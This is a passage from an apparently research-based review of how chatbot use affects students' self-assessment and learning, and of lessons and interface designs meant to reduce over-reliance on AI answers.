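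The researchers' statistical model had put the overestimate in Study 1 at about twice that in the earlier sample. Study 2 is the better comparison, because both groups came from the same source and had the same reason to be accurate. On this evidence, ChatGPT raised people's scores but barely changed how poorly they judged those scores. The payment did not make people accurate, but both groups expected it, so the experiment can't show whether it helped.

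### Overrating ChatGPT

Participants in Study 1 also estimated how they would do without AI and how ChatGPT would do alone. They did so before and after the problems:

| Estimated number right out of 20 | Before | After | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Me with ChatGPT | 15.96 | 16.50 | 12.98 |
| Me without AI | 11.64 | 11.61 | 9.45 in the earlier sample |
| ChatGPT alone | 16.54 | 17.74 | 13.65 |

On average, working through 20 problems with ChatGPT did not change what people thought they could do alone, so they did not mistake the assisted result for their own ability. They overestimated ChatGPT's score by about four points, roughly as much as they overestimated their joint score. The estimates for ChatGPT vary too much for a 20-point scale, so some participants must have entered impossible scores above 20, and the true overestimate was probably a little smaller.

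This suggests a different mistake from the physics student's. Someone who pastes in a problem and copies the reply will judge the result by how good she thinks the chatbot is. In Study 1, 59% of participants described using ChatGPT in roughly this way, and only 22% said they used it to check answers they had worked out themselves. *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, an account of the work by the Finnish research institute HIIT, reports that most users rarely sent more than one message per problem. The average in Study 1 was about 2.4, so a minority presumably sent many. Someone who makes this mistake needs better information about the chatbot's accuracy rather than a lesson in modesty about her own reasoning.

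The participants had no reason to learn logic and took no later test without AI. Fernandes and colleagues say that their study does not support conclusions about learning with AI.

In a later experiment, reported in *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people did predict their scores on a six-question final test. On average they underestimated themselves, by 0.93 questions in the group without AI and by 0.53 in the group with ordinary AI help. Three other groups, whose AI help came with feedback on their thinking, a reward for effort or both, fell in between. People who had used AI underestimated themselves less, which is the direction teachers would worry about, but the differences among the five groups were not statistically significant.

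The difficulty of the questions may explain why one experiment found overestimation and the other underestimation. People tend to overestimate their scores on hard tests and underestimate them on easy ones, and the law-school problems were hard.

### The Dunning–Kruger pattern

The Dunning–Kruger effect is the tendency of the weakest performers to overestimate themselves most. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* reports that in Kruger and Dunning's original studies, the bottom quarter placed themselves at the 62nd percentile on average, about 50 points too high. Kruger and Dunning's explanation was that people need the same skills to do a task well as to recognise that they have done it badly.

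Part of the pattern can appear without any such deficit. In a hypothetical class, 100 students know exactly the same physics. They average 12 right on a 20-question test, and each guesses that they got 14. Because luck varies, the unluckiest quarter will average about 9 and overestimate by 5, while the luckiest quarter will average about 15 and underestimate by 1. A graph of these results would look like the Dunning–Kruger effect, although all the students have the same insight and made the same guess.

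This artefact, called regression to the mean, arises whenever a researcher sorts people by a score that depends partly on luck and then compares their estimates with that same score. Having a maximum score adds to it, because someone who scores 19 out of 20 can overestimate by only one point.

Fernandes and colleagues tried to allow for both problems with a model that estimates each person's underlying skill, *θ*:

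average share right = Φ(*θ*)

estimated share right = Φ((*θ* + *b*) ÷ *σ*)

The function Φ turns a position on the bell curve into a share, reversing *z* in the formula for *d*′. The term *b* is the group's general overconfidence. If *σ* is 1, estimates rise with skill as they should, apart from that shared overconfidence. If *σ* is greater than 1, they rise too slowly, so weak performers overestimate more than their luck and the group's overconfidence can explain.

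Without AI, *σ* was 1.78 in the earlier sample and 1.53 in Study 2. With ChatGPT it was 1.01 and 1.13, neither clearly different from 1. The researchers conclude that using AI eliminated the Dunning–Kruger effect.

The pattern became weaker in the raw scores but did not disappear. Among ChatGPT users in Study 1, the lowest-scoring group overestimated their scores by 4.5 points and the highest-scoring group by 1.7, a statistically significant difference. In the model, the shared overconfidence and the 20-point maximum can produce such a gap even when *σ* is 1.

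ChatGPT had also made the scores very similar. More than half of the participants in Study 1 scored 14, 15 or 16. When many people hand in answers from the same source, their scores are a poor measure of their own skill, so a flatter pattern does not necessarily mean that the weaker reasoners had gained insight. Fernandes and colleagues themselves suggest that AI may have made people equally skilled but left them unaware of how well they had done.

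### Self-rated AI literacy

People who used ChatGPT also completed a 31-item questionnaire on AI literacy, meaning skill in using AI systems and knowledge of how they work and fail. Those who rated their technical understanding higher overestimated their scores more, with a correlation of 0.21 in Study 1 and 0.20 in Study 2. Their actual scores were no better or worse than other people's.

These correlations account for about 4% of the differences between people. They may arise simply because both measures are self-ratings, and someone who rates her knowledge of AI generously is likely to rate her test score generously too. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that people with little knowledge may overrate their AI literacy. A factual test of AI knowledge would be a better measure. Only an experiment that taught some people about AI and not others could show whether learning about it makes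 them overconfident.

### Better essays without more knowledge

The term metacognitive laziness comes from an experiment with 117 university students, published online in December 2024. The researchers randomly assigned the students to do a writing task with ChatGPT, a human expert, writing-analytics tools or no extra help. The ChatGPT group improved its essay scores most, but did not differ significantly from the others in how much knowledge it gained or how well it transferred it. A student in this group who judged her learning by her essay would therefore have overestimated how much she had learned.

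The experiment did not find that ChatGPT made students learn *less*. With about 29 students per group, it could reliably detect only differences of roughly three quarters of a standard deviation or more, so it could easily have missed a moderate gain or loss in knowledge.

The researchers also recorded what students did as they worked. The groups differed in how often and in what order they used self-regulated learning processes, such as planning and evaluating. These records are stronger evidence than a questionnaire about study habits, but they do not explain why the groups worked differently. A student who spends less time evaluating her draft may be avoiding the effort, may have a draft that needs less work, or may have decided that ChatGPT is the better editor.

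Motivation after the task was similar in all four groups, which is some evidence against laziness in the everyday sense. The researchers described metacognitive laziness only as something AI might trigger. Testing for laziness would require observing whether students skip a check that they have time for, know how to do and expect to be useful.

### Practice and exams in a Turkish high school

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, measured students' work with AI and their later work without it. According to PsyPost, the experiment took place at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023, with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes in grades 9 to 11. Students practised maths over four 90-minute sessions. The control group had textbooks and notes, a second group had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third had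 GPT Tutor, which had instructions designed to protect learning.

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that students with GPT Base did 48% better than the control group in practice, and those with GPT Tutor did 127% better. In a later exam without AI, the GPT Base group did 17% worse than the control group. The safeguards in GPT Tutor largely prevented this harm. These percentages are relative, so if the control group had averaged 50 points both times, the GPT Base group would have averaged 74 in practice and about 41 in the exam.

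Students who had used GPT Base did not notice that it had harmed their learning. In surveys, they rated their learning and exam performance no lower than the control group rated its own. Those who had used GPT Tutor thought they had done better in the exam, although they had not.

This is more direct evidence than the law-school problems provide about how students judge what they have learned, because the participants were students judging their own learning and their work without AI. But they were in a poor position to notice that they had learned less. A student with GPT Base knows how her practice went and perhaps how the exam felt, but not how she would have done with only the textbook. She could estimate her exam mark perfectly and still not see that the chatbot had lowered it.

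A teacher can provide some of the missing comparison. Each student could practise one topic with the chatbot and another without it, then take a short test on both a week later. Half the class would swap topics, in case one is harder.

### Ten years of maths problems

In the Turkish experiment, the researchers decided who used AI, whereas *Faster Completion, Less Learning* studies students who could decide for themselves. Its data come from ALEKS, an online maths platform owned by the publisher McGraw Hill, which employs four of the paper's five researchers.

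The researchers could not see whether anyone used a chatbot, so they compared two kinds of problem. Students can paste a word problem into a chatbot in seconds, but a graph problem on ALEKS requires them to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen, which was much harder to hand over during the period studied. If students were using AI, time spent on word problems should have fallen relative to time spent on graph problems once ChatGPT was available.

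A study of 3.2 million records from 2015 to 2025 found that relative time on word problems fell over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. It fell by 26.9% for college students, 31.3% for high-school students and 9.0% for middle-school students, but the study found no change in Grade 5. In a separate college placement test, students also sped up on word problems when they worked unsupervised, but not when someone was watching them.

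The researchers then looked at questions that the placement test had assigned at random to measure retention. They compared changes in the odds of a right answer on word problems with changes on graph problems:

| | Answers analysed | Change in odds over eleven quarters | If 60% had been right before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised test | 6,698 | Down 25% | About 53% right |
| Unsupervised test | 3,223 | Up 85% | About 74% right |

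Students tested under supervision seemed to remember less about word problems than before, while those tested without supervision appeared to know more. The obvious explanation is that students let AI do some of their practice and, when unsupervised, some of the test.

The estimate of the loss is imprecise, since the data fit a fall in the odds of anywhere from 2% to 44%. The study times and test results also come from different groups of students, so the study can't show whether the students who rushed their homework were the ones who later forgot the method. The test results could have other explanations. Students whose schooling the pandemic had disrupted may have read less well, which would have hurt their scores on word problems more than on graph problems, and cheating could still have raised the unsupervised scores. Neither disrupted schooling nor cheating would easily explain why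 homework times fell as they did. FutureEd, an outside commentator on the study, cautions that a single study is not enough to establish how far AI is harming learning.

The study did not measure what students thought they had learned, but it suggests how they might be misled. ALEKS estimates mastery from students' answers, so if a student pastes in a chatbot's answers, the platform may overestimate what she knows. Its progress report could then reinforce her mistaken belief that she has learned the material.

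### Metacognitive decoupling

Koch has proposed a theory called *AI-mediated metacognitive decoupling* to connect these findings. When people work without tools, the quality of their work is a reasonable guide to their understanding, since a novice's essay usually shows the writer's inexperience. AI weakens this link, so Koch distinguishes between the work a person produces, their understanding, their opinion of their own ability and their calibration.

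Decoupling occurs when the work improves much more than the understanding behind it, people's opinions of themselves rise about as much as the quality of the work, and calibration stays the same or gets worse.

In Study 2 by Fernandes and colleagues, people with ChatGPT scored 3.6 points higher than people without it and estimated their scores 3.5 points higher, which fits the second condition very well. But they were estimating their joint score with ChatGPT, which really was higher. In Study 1, people's opinion of what they could do *without* AI did not change, although the theory would predict a rise if they had judged themselves by the quality of the joint work.

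Koch also calls worse metacognitive accuracy one of the clearest findings on AI use, citing the four-point overestimate. But in Study 2, people without AI overestimated by just as much, which counts against this claim. It does not refute the theory, because the third condition allows calibration to stay the same. The condition is easy to meet, since only an improvement in calibration would count against it.

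The proposal is more useful on feedback. Koch suggests that students who practise with AI lose information about how well they can do alone. Failing at a problem is unpleasant, but it shows the physics student that she has not learned the method. If the chatbot steps in before she fails, she never finds out. This would explain why the students with GPT Base saw no harm.

Koch, an independent researcher, built the theory from other people's studies and offers its predictions for future work to test. A proper test would have to measure all four variables in the same students, including their understanding without AI. Koch acknowledges that the related studies shed light on only parts of the process.

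### Copying and claims of decline

Writers who report lasting harm often claim more than this evidence supports. *How the use of artificial intelligence harms college students' ability to learn* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in *Scientific Reports* of students who copy answers from AI without verifying them. Petrova writes that these students "experience declines" in their ability to learn independently, and that copying is associated with less belief in their own abilities and less motivation to learn.

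The associations that Petrova describes do not establish that students declined or that copying caused a decline. To show a decline, researchers must measure the same students at least twice, and to attribute it to copying, they must also rule out other causes. The same associations would appear if students who already had little confidence or motivation copied more, which is quite likely.

If students who copy from a chatbot think less of their own abilities, they are not mistaking its work for theirs. They may know that they could not have done it themselves. Such a student might study less because she sees no point, and defer to the chatbot more because she doesn't trust herself.

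The Corvallis Advocate's *OSU Learns STEM Students Lean on AI Too Much* makes the stronger claim that there is a "self-reinforcing cognitive debt cycle" in which thinking skills steadily decline. The claim is based on the survey that linked heavier AI use with less reflection in 299 STEM students. That survey was done only once, so it cannot show a cycle.

Some experimental evidence supports one step of such a cycle. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* describes three randomised experiments in which AI help improved people's performance in maths and reading but made them less persistent, and less successful, on later tasks without it. A student who gives up sooner has more reason to ask the chatbot next time, and this could happen whether or not she misjudges what she has learned.

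### Does misjudged learning lead to deference?

To show that misjudged learning makes students defer more later, a researcher would have to follow the same students over time. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, studied human problem-solving in three waves, and a study of this question could use a similar schedule over a semester. Each wave would have five steps:

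1. Students practise a topic with a chatbot, and the researcher keeps the logs.
2. They predict their score on a test of that topic without AI.
3. They take the test. The prediction minus the score is the misjudgment.
4. They choose how much more to study.
5. They judge chatbot answers to new problems, some with seeded errors, which gives their *d*′ and *c*.

The logs matter because students' reports of their AI use are unreliable. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* cites a study of 70 undergraduates in which more than half of those whose work showed clear signs of AI use denied using it.

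The researcher would then test whether students who overestimated their learning in one wave followed more wrong advice in the next, controlling for how much they already knew and how much wrong advice they were already following. Without these controls, students who are always overconfident and always deferential would make it look as if one causes the other. A better test would compare each student with herself, to see whether she defers more than usual after overestimating her learning more than usual.

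Even that would not be conclusive, because a busy month could cause both. The researcher could instead change the misjudgment directly. All students would practise with the chatbot and take the test without AI, but only a randomly chosen half would see their test results straight away. The rest would see only their marks for the assisted practice until the study ended. Both groups would get the same practice from taking the test, so any later difference between them should come from what they learned about themselves. To have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, the study would need about 175 students in each group.

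Students who see their results might study more, know more by the next wave and get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their *d*′ would then rise, which would mean that misjudging their learning had harmed their judgment of the chatbot's answers mainly by leaving them with too little knowledge. But seeing the results might instead only lower their confidence. They would then follow more of the chatbot's advice, right and wrong, so *c* would fall and *d*′ would stay the same. That would mean that overrating themselves had made them defer less.

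## Lessons and workshops that teach students to evaluate chatbot answers

In *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026), 91.6% of surveyed university students endorsed verifying what generative AI produces, but the students reported less progress in judging whether its output was accurate. A lesson that only tells students to check a chatbot's answers would therefore repeat what most of them already believe.

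Two experiments in schools tried to teach more than that, and their results seem to conflict. A short text about ChatGPT did not clearly help Estonian students reject its wrong answers, while a two-hour workshop changed how French students used a chatbot.

### A four-minute text in Estonia

For *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) invited 72 schools, and ten took part. They analysed results from 36 final-year students aged 18 or 19. They had randomly assigned 19 of these students to read a full text about ChatGPT and 17 to read only its opening, which described what ChatGPT is and what it does well.

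The full text explained that ChatGPT works by predicting the next word. It gave advice on writing prompts and described typical failures, with screenshots: ChatGPT invents facts, makes mistakes in simple maths and logic, and sounds sure when it is wrong. It ended by advising students to ask the same question several times, ask for the reasoning and check facts elsewhere. Students spent an average of 4.3 minutes on the full text and 0.9 minutes on the opening.

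They then worked on eight puzzles from a maths competition for 7th and 8th graders. Each puzzle came with a screenshot of ChatGPT-4o's solution, which was right for four puzzles and wrong for the other four. Students either used the solution or picked from four other answers. The values of *d*′ (discrimination) and *c* (response bias) are rough calculations from the averages.

| | Full text | Opening only |
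|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions accepted (over-reliance) | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Right solutions rejected (under-reliance) | 36.8% | 19.1% |
| *d*′ | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| *c* | −0.15 | −0.51 |

The difference in over-reliance was not statistically significant, but the study was too small to reliably detect anything except a very large effect. With groups of 19 and 17, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference if the text halved over-reliance from 56% to 28%, an effect of about 0.96 standard deviations. By a rough calculation, the data are consistent with anything from a fall of 27 percentage points to a rise of 13. Puppart and Aru suggest that a larger study would probably not find a large effect, but their results can't rule one out. Detecting a fall of 10 points would take about 135 students in each group.

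Under-reliance rose significantly (p = 0.025), though only by about 0.7 of a puzzle per student. A general distrust of ChatGPT remains a good explanation. Puppart and Aru doubt it because distrust should also have reduced over-reliance, but over-reliance did fall by seven points. The explanation would also fit two image-classification experiments described in TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, in which urging people to be sceptical of an AI tended to worsen their performance.

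Another possible cause is that the researchers excluded five students who read the full text in under 30 seconds. This removed, from only one group, hasty readers who might also have accepted solutions hastily.

The test gave students little chance to use the three tips. They couldn't question a screenshot, it already showed ChatGPT's reasoning, and a web search is not much help with a logic puzzle. Their only real option was to solve the puzzle themselves, and many apparently couldn't. Students who rejected a wrong solution then chose the right answer 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Students got 43% of the puzzles right, less than the 50% they would have scored by accepting every solution.

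### A two-hour workshop in France

Clerc and colleagues gave their workshop to students aged 13 to 15 at a French middle school. It began with an explanation of how language models generate text and why fluent replies can be wrong or incomplete. The class discussed common problems in chatbot replies, and small groups then practised with a goal and a first prompt. They predicted whether the prompt would get a satisfactory reply, tried it, judged the reply, and revised the prompt or continued the conversation if necessary. None of the practice used the science problems from the later test.

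Two days later, 76 workshop students and 40 students who had not attended the workshop worked on six science problems with a chatbot, following much the same steps as in Abdelghani and colleagues' study. Students could accept or replace the six suggested prompts, three of which left out important information.

| | Workshop | No workshop | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified prompts accepted | 51.5% | 66.7% | 0.022 |
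| Well-specified prompts accepted | 74.4% | 79.2% | 0.385 |
| Follow-up questions after accepting an underspecified prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% | < 0.001 |
| *d*′ for prompts | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.150 |
| Final score out of 20 | 11.38 | 10.29 | 0.040 |

The strongest result is that workshop students asked follow-up questions after vague replies about twice as often, which is a form of control in Nelson and Narens's sense. The researchers did not collect the conversations, to protect students' privacy, so they can't tell how good the questions were. Workshop students' ratings of the replies also depended more on whether the prompt was well specified.

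There is less evidence that the workshop made students better at recognising a poor prompt. The difference in *d*′ was not significant, and neither was a direct test of whether the workshop affected the two kinds of prompt differently. Clerc and colleagues suggest that students became more likely to act on their doubts, which would fit the follow-up questions.

The workshop may have helped students write better prompts. Students who didn't attend scored about 4 points lower when they replaced a well-specified prompt than when they accepted one, while workshop students showed no such drop. But students chose which prompts to replace, so the problems where they replaced prompts may have differed in other ways.

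The improvement in final scores is small and uncertain. The researchers used a rank-based test because the scores were unevenly distributed. An ordinary comparison of the two averages would give a p-value of about 0.10. Students could also use the chatbot throughout, so the scores don't measure how much science they learned.

The design has other weaknesses. Which classes attended the workshop depended on timetables, and the researchers had no earlier measure of science ability, so the workshop classes may have been stronger from the start. The analysis treats students as independent, although classmates share teachers and lessons, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are. Another 27 students attended the workshop but missed the test. Workshop students had to attend two sessions to be included and comparison students only one, so the workshop group may contain more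 regular attenders.

The study also measured how students handled prompts and replies more than whether they detected false claims. A reply to an underspecified prompt was likely to be generic or incomplete, but it could still be true. Clerc and colleagues explicitly excluded checking facts against outside sources from the workshop and the test, so a student could ask excellent follow-up questions and still accept a false figure such as 51 metres.

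Students' questionnaire answers explained little of this. Their views on generative AI correlated with their final scores at 0.01, and their self-rated metacognition at 0.04. The workshop changed students' behaviour but hardly changed how they described themselves. In Estonia, the full text made students feel better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but there was no sign that they were better at judging its solutions.

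Self-ratings are a poor way to choose between lessons. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), US adults who played the part of a language model being trained rated their AI literacy clearly higher than a control group did, at 55.2 on average compared with 51.4. But people who rate their technical knowledge of AI highly also tend to overestimate their test scores more.

### Do the two school studies conflict?

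The studies differ in almost every way that could matter:

| | Estonia | France |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 36, aged 18–19, from ten schools | 116, aged 13–15, from one school |
| Assignment | Random, by student | By class timetable |
| Lesson | About four minutes of reading alone | Two hours of explanation, discussion and practice |
| Main content | Facts about ChatGPT, with tips | Facts, then practice in judging prompts and replies |
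| Delay before the test | None | Two days |
| Test | Accept or reject fixed solutions, half of them wrong | Improve prompts, rate replies and ask questions |

Practice may work where teaching facts does not, but the French workshop also lasted about 30 times as long as the Estonian intervention and took place in a classroom. Its test let students do what they had practised, while the Estonian test mostly did not. Any of these differences could explain the results, as could the students' ages or existing differences between the French classes.

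Short texts sometimes work. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance among university students. They also cite a 2021 experiment by Chiang and Yin in which a short text reduced over-reliance by warning people that an AI did worse on unfamiliar data. This warning told people when to distrust the AI, which is more useful than knowing that it sometimes makes mistakes. Neither experiment used a chatbot like ChatGPT.

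The two school results may be compatible. Acceptance of underspecified prompts fell by 15 points, and a fall of that size for wrong solutions is well within the range consistent with the Estonian data. In both studies, trained students accepted less of what they were offered, whether good or bad, and neither study found a significant improvement in telling good from bad.

A better comparison would randomly assign many classes to two hours of practice, ordinary science or facts about chatbots, then give every class both kinds of test. If practice improved only prompts and follow-up questions, the French workshop would have taught students to use a chatbot more actively but not to catch its errors better.

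### Doctors and medical students

Wrong advice can still mislead people after much longer training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

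According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. Doctors given flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the whole gap came from the three cases with flawed recommendations, it was about 28 points on each of those cases.

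Every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so the trial can't show that the course failed. Untrained doctors might have done even worse. The trial also had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't separate the harm from bad advice from the benefit of good advice. The better-scoring doctors had three more correct recommendations to draw on, which may explain part of the gap in scores.

A pilot with medical students has a similar limitation, because it had no comparison group. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) reports on 185 second-year students who attended an introductory lecture on what AI can and can't do, then ranked possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. After using it, 65 were more accurate and 26 were less accurate. The students who had been least accurate at first improved most. Because all the students were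 given the lecture, the study can't show whether more of them would have become less accurate without it.

Hayden and colleagues also conclude that students did not reliably distinguish helpful from harmful influence. Students whose accuracy improved and those whose accuracy fell both rated the AI as more influential than students whose accuracy stayed the same did. But a student misled by the chatbot is right to say that it influenced her. To find out whether she noticed the harm, the researchers would have had to ask whether the influence was good or bad.

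Other medical students rarely followed the chatbot. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) had 186 fourth-year students make diagnoses and then read ChatGPT's arguments for different ones. Students changed only 15.3% of their diagnoses without a warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes, and 15.9% with one. The cases were deliberately ambiguous, so keeping the first diagnosis was often reasonable. Because students changed so few diagnoses even without a warning, the experiment was also a poor test of whether one would help students who usually accept what they read.

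Convincing but wrong explanations seem particularly dangerous for beginners. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading AI explanations made their diagnoses less accurate, while correct explanations did not significantly improve them. After misleading explanations, students were not reliably more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. Lessons for beginners therefore need to include practice with wrong explanations as well as wrong final answers.

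### Lateral reading

The best-supported lessons in checking information come from research on websites. One method is lateral reading, which means leaving an unfamiliar page to check it against other sources. Professional fact-checkers do this by opening new browser tabs, while students tend to stay on the page and judge it by its appearance and content.

In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, researchers randomly assigned classrooms across an urban school district to lessons in lateral reading or ordinary teaching. Students who had the lessons improved significantly in judging whether online content was credible. Sam Wineburg, whose research team developed the approach, describes what seems to be the same study in Education Week (2023). He reports that the lessons, taught in Lincoln, Nebraska, nearly doubled students' ability to make wise choices compared with regular classes.

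A larger project in Canada taught 2,278 middle-school and high-school students to investigate sources, check claims and trace information to its original context. In *Instruction Increases Canadian Students' Preference for and Use of Lateral Reading Strategies*, Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues compared 316 of these students with 287 who had the same teachers but had not taken the course. The instruction made students more likely to read laterally. The researchers also gave 994 students a delayed test, whereas none of the studies of chatbot lessons described here tested students after more than a few days.

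Breakstone (2025), of the Digital Inquiry Group, which produces such lessons, counts 14 studies with about 10,000 participants in six countries. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* reports a trial with 2,666 German adults in which two short interventions produced small improvements in judging news sources and claims, some of them too small to distinguish from zero.

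Chatbots make lateral reading harder. Students learn to ask who is behind a website, but a chatbot's answer has no single author whose reputation they can look up, so they have to check the claim itself, as one of the two German interventions taught. If they turn to a web search, the results may also begin with another AI-written summary.

Following the chatbot's own links is a weaker check than finding a separate source, because the chatbot chose them to go with its answer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) studied 46 doctors who answered medical questions with and without a language model. The table covers questions on which the doctor and the model had disagreed:

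| | No citation judged supportive | At least one citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice after a wrong first answer (RAIR) | 34% | 77% |
| Kept a right first answer against wrong advice (RSR) | 92% | 35% |

The doctors were much more likely to follow advice when they thought a citation supported it, whether the advice was right or wrong. By a rough calculation, *d*′, a measure of how well they distinguished right advice from wrong, fell from about 1.0 to 0.35. The researchers did not assign supportive citations at random, and wrong advice with a plausible citation may simply be harder to detect. Still, a student who is told to "check the sources" and opens only the chatbot's links could become more confident in a wrong answer.

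Teachers can find lessons that apply lateral reading to chatbots. In Digital Inquiry Group's *AI Chatbot Claims*, students learn how chatbots produce information and then investigate some of their claims. Mah's *How do I fact-check AI search results?* offers a 60-minute lesson from Stanford with similar aims. But no published trial seems to have tested whether lateral reading lessons help students accept a chatbot's right answers and reject its wrong ones. Lateral reading should transfer best to checking facts, quotations and references. It would not help much with the cart problem, where the evidence is the graph on the student's page.

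### What official frameworks ask for

Official guidance on AI literacy usually lists judging AI output as a goal. Under the draft framework that the OECD and the European Commission released in May 2025, students should evaluate whether to accept, revise or reject AI output. Washington State, in its guidance, tells students to "critically evaluate" AI. Wineburg and Ziv (2024), in *What Makes Students (and the Rest of Us) Fall for AI Misinformation?*, object that such an instruction does not teach students how.

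Their objection is fair. A framework can set a sensible goal before anyone knows how to reach it, but a school that adopts the goal still needs a lesson that works. Both documents came out before Clerc and colleagues' results. The Estonian text covered much of what such guidance recommends, including how chatbots work, their limitations and the need to verify facts, but students who read it were no better at judging ChatGPT's solutions.

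### A lesson sequence

The following sequence combines the more promising parts of these lessons. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| 1. Students solve a few problems alone, say how sure they are of each answer, and see which were right. | Tested on adults. Ma and colleagues' feedback improved calibration but did not significantly reduce acceptance of wrong advice. |
| 2. The teacher briefly explains how chatbots work, what they do well and where they fail. | Tested in Estonia without the later steps. Over-reliance did not clearly fall, and students rejected more right answers. |
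| 3. Students judge a mixture of right and wrong replies, and learn after each whether they judged it correctly. | Untested as a lesson for students. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, adults who got feedback and payment told right from wrong advice much better. |
| 4. Students revise weak prompts and ask follow-up questions about incomplete replies. | Tested in France, without random assignment. Students asked more follow-up questions. |
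| 5. Students check replies against evidence that the chatbot did not supply. | Lateral reading is tested on websites but untested on chatbot answers. |
| 6. Some weeks later, students judge replies to new problems without a reminder. | Untested for chatbot answers. |

Step 3 needs the most preparation. Mahmoud recommends that software students repeatedly meet output that is correct, obviously wrong, subtly wrong, plausible but unsuited to the context, or correct for the wrong reason. For the cart problem, a teacher could prepare these replies:

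- 48 metres, from the triangle and the rectangle, which is correct.
- 480 metres, which is obviously wrong for a cart that never exceeds 6 metres per second.
- 51 metres, from the misread bend in the graph.
- 36 metres, which is the right distance for the steady part of the journey but leaves out the first 4 seconds.
- 48 metres, because the cart "travelled at 6 metres per second for 8 seconds". The number is right, but the cart held that speed for only 6 seconds.

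About half of the replies in the exercise should be entirely correct. The teacher should also vary the length and tone of the replies independently of whether they are right. In programming, step 5 could mean running tests on the code, and in physics it could mean going back to the graph.

Questions that make students reflect while they use a chatbot could reinforce these habits. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, students accepted 39.7% of wrong recommendations with such questions and 62.4% without them. A teacher with time for only one step should probably choose step 3, because students practice both accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones, and the teacher can see from their responses which they find harder.

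## Prompts and rules at the moment of use

A student who has been taught to check answers has to remember to do it, perhaps weeks later. A teacher or software designer can instead build the check into the task. A homework platform could lock the chatbot until she enters her own answer, delay its reply, or ask her a question before she submits. It could also give hints before solutions, or insert wrong replies and tell her immediately whether she caught them.

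### Cognitive forcing

The first of these ideas came to AI research from medicine. A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that interrupts a quick judgment so that the person thinks the decision through. Doctors' checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" are examples.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such steps on 199 US adults (average age 37) from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks. For each photograph of a meal, participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions but picked the wrong ingredient on 3 of every 12 questions.

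In one forcing design, participants answered first and could change their answer after seeing the AI's. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion. In the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. The comparison designs showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately. The results below are for picking the right ingredient. The row for questions the AI got right is a rough calculation from the other averages.

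| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right when the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs clearly reduced over-reliance, though people using them still did much worse on those questions than people without an AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so people must have lost some of the benefit of good advice. By these averages, *d*′ rose from about 0.2 to 0.5. If people behaved the same way with a better AI, forcing would lower their overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about 79% of the time, which many chatbots already are on schoolwork.

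Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing helped people with a high need for cognition, who enjoy effortful thinking, more than others. Their evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. When the AI was wrong, people with a high need for cognition got the whole task right 11% of the time with forcing and 2% without it. For people with a low need for cognition, the figures were 6% and 3%, a difference that chance could explain. But the two groups improved almost equally at picking the ingredient (by 21 and 17 percentage points).

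People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64) but not harder, and their lower ratings for trust and preference could have been due to chance. According to the paper's abstract, people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, but this claim rests largely on correlations. People who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong.

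The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to choose a wait over an answer-first rule.

### Reflection questions during an AI search

Reflection questions are meant to prompt the monitoring that students often skip. Singh, Guan and Rieh (2025), in *Enhancing Critical Thinking in Generative AI Search with Metacognitive Prompts*, tested them on 40 students at the University of Texas at Austin. The students had up to 25 minutes to research how AI is affecting education, using the AI search tool Perplexity and taking notes.

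Half of them also received prompts, which a researcher watching over Zoom sent by hand. The first asked what qualities they wanted in Perplexity's replies. Later ones asked whether a reply matched their expectations, whether they had understood it and which perspectives they might be missing. The last asked for a summary.

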